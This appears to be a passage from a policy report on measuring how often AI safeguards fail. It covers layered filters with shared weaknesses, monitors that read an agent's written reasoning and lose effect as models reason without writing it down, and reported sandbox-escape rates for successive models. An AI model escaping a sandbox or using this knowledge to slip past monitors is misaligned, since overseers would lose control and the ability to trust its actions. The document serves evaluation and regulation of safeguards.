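Layered safeguards may share weaknesses, because a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past a filter built from a similar model. At modest failure rates, red-teamers can measure the joint failure rate instead of assuming that the safeguards fail independently. If three safeguards each miss one attempt in ten, the joint rate calculated by assuming independence is one in 1,000. Red-teamers can check it by attacking all three together 3,000 times and counting the successes, which will include any caused by shared weaknesses. If each safeguard missed one attempt in 1,000, the calculated joint rate would be 10^-9, which would be impractical to check.

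A safeguard can also get worse without anyone changing it. Many monitors are language models that read an agent's actions and written reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with at most six minutes for the other models tested before it. When a model needs to write down less of its reasoning, a monitor can learn less from it. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A miss rate measured with last year's model may therefore be too low for this year's.

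Updates also limit how much evidence developers can collect. In Anthropic's weakened sandbox, the rate fell from 39 percent for Mythos 5 to 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2. This was an improvement, but a regulator could not have predicted the second figure from the first. Bengio and colleagues cite the rapid pace of development as one reason there is so little systematic evidence on how well safeguards work. If a developer replaces a model every 60 days, showing a failure probability of 10^-2 takes five campaigns a day, 10^-3 takes 50, and 10^-5 takes 5,000. Even at those rates, the result would be ready only when the model was due to be replaced.

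### Modest bands or qualitative rules?

The case for modest bands, from 10^-1 to 10^-3 per demand, is that developers can test them. For example, a developer might claim that a team of two trained chemists with ordinary access and 20 hours will get prohibited help in fewer than one campaign in 100. An outside assessor could run 300 campaigns and find that the claim is false. Repeating the test on the next version would show whether the safeguard had improved.

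Probability bands would be useful even when a safeguard fails to meet them. Current safeguards probably do not meet even the 10^-1 band against skilled red-teamers who have several hours. If a developer had to publish that result beside a better one for novices, readers would know which attackers the safeguard stops and which it only delays.

The case against giving any number is that it will be misleading. Khlaaf, who rejects hardware-style failure rates for software, also argues that risk assessment for general-purpose models is intractable unless someone first defines the conditions in which they are supposed to work. Ziosi and colleagues add that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A developer could also train a filter on the test attacks until it met its target, without making it any better at stopping new ones.

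These objections are weaker against a probability band for a defined attack, and assessors can reduce the risk of training to the test by keeping their attacks secret and changing them. Khlaaf does not reject bands altogether. In an example based on MIL-STD-882E, Khlaaf rates the likelihood of biased output from a language model as "Occasional", between 10^-3 and 10^-1. Khlaaf does not specify whether that is per request, per user or per year, which a usable band would need to define first.

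Qualitative rules are better for what testing cannot measure. A regulator could require that preventing an attacker from causing mass casualties never depend on a single safeguard, that developers repeat their tests after every significant update, and that at least one monitor not depend on the model's written reasoning. These rules do not require forecasting how many attackers there will be or how clever they are. However, a developer can technically comply by adding a second safeguard that hardly works. Setting a modest probability band for each safeguard, and another for all of them together, would expose such a safeguard.

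The band should also no longer apply when its assumptions fail. If someone discovers a reliable way past a safeguard, its failure probability against anyone who knows the method is close to one, regardless of the results of 3,000 earlier test campaigns. The developer then needs a rule for how quickly to repair the safeguard or restrict the model.
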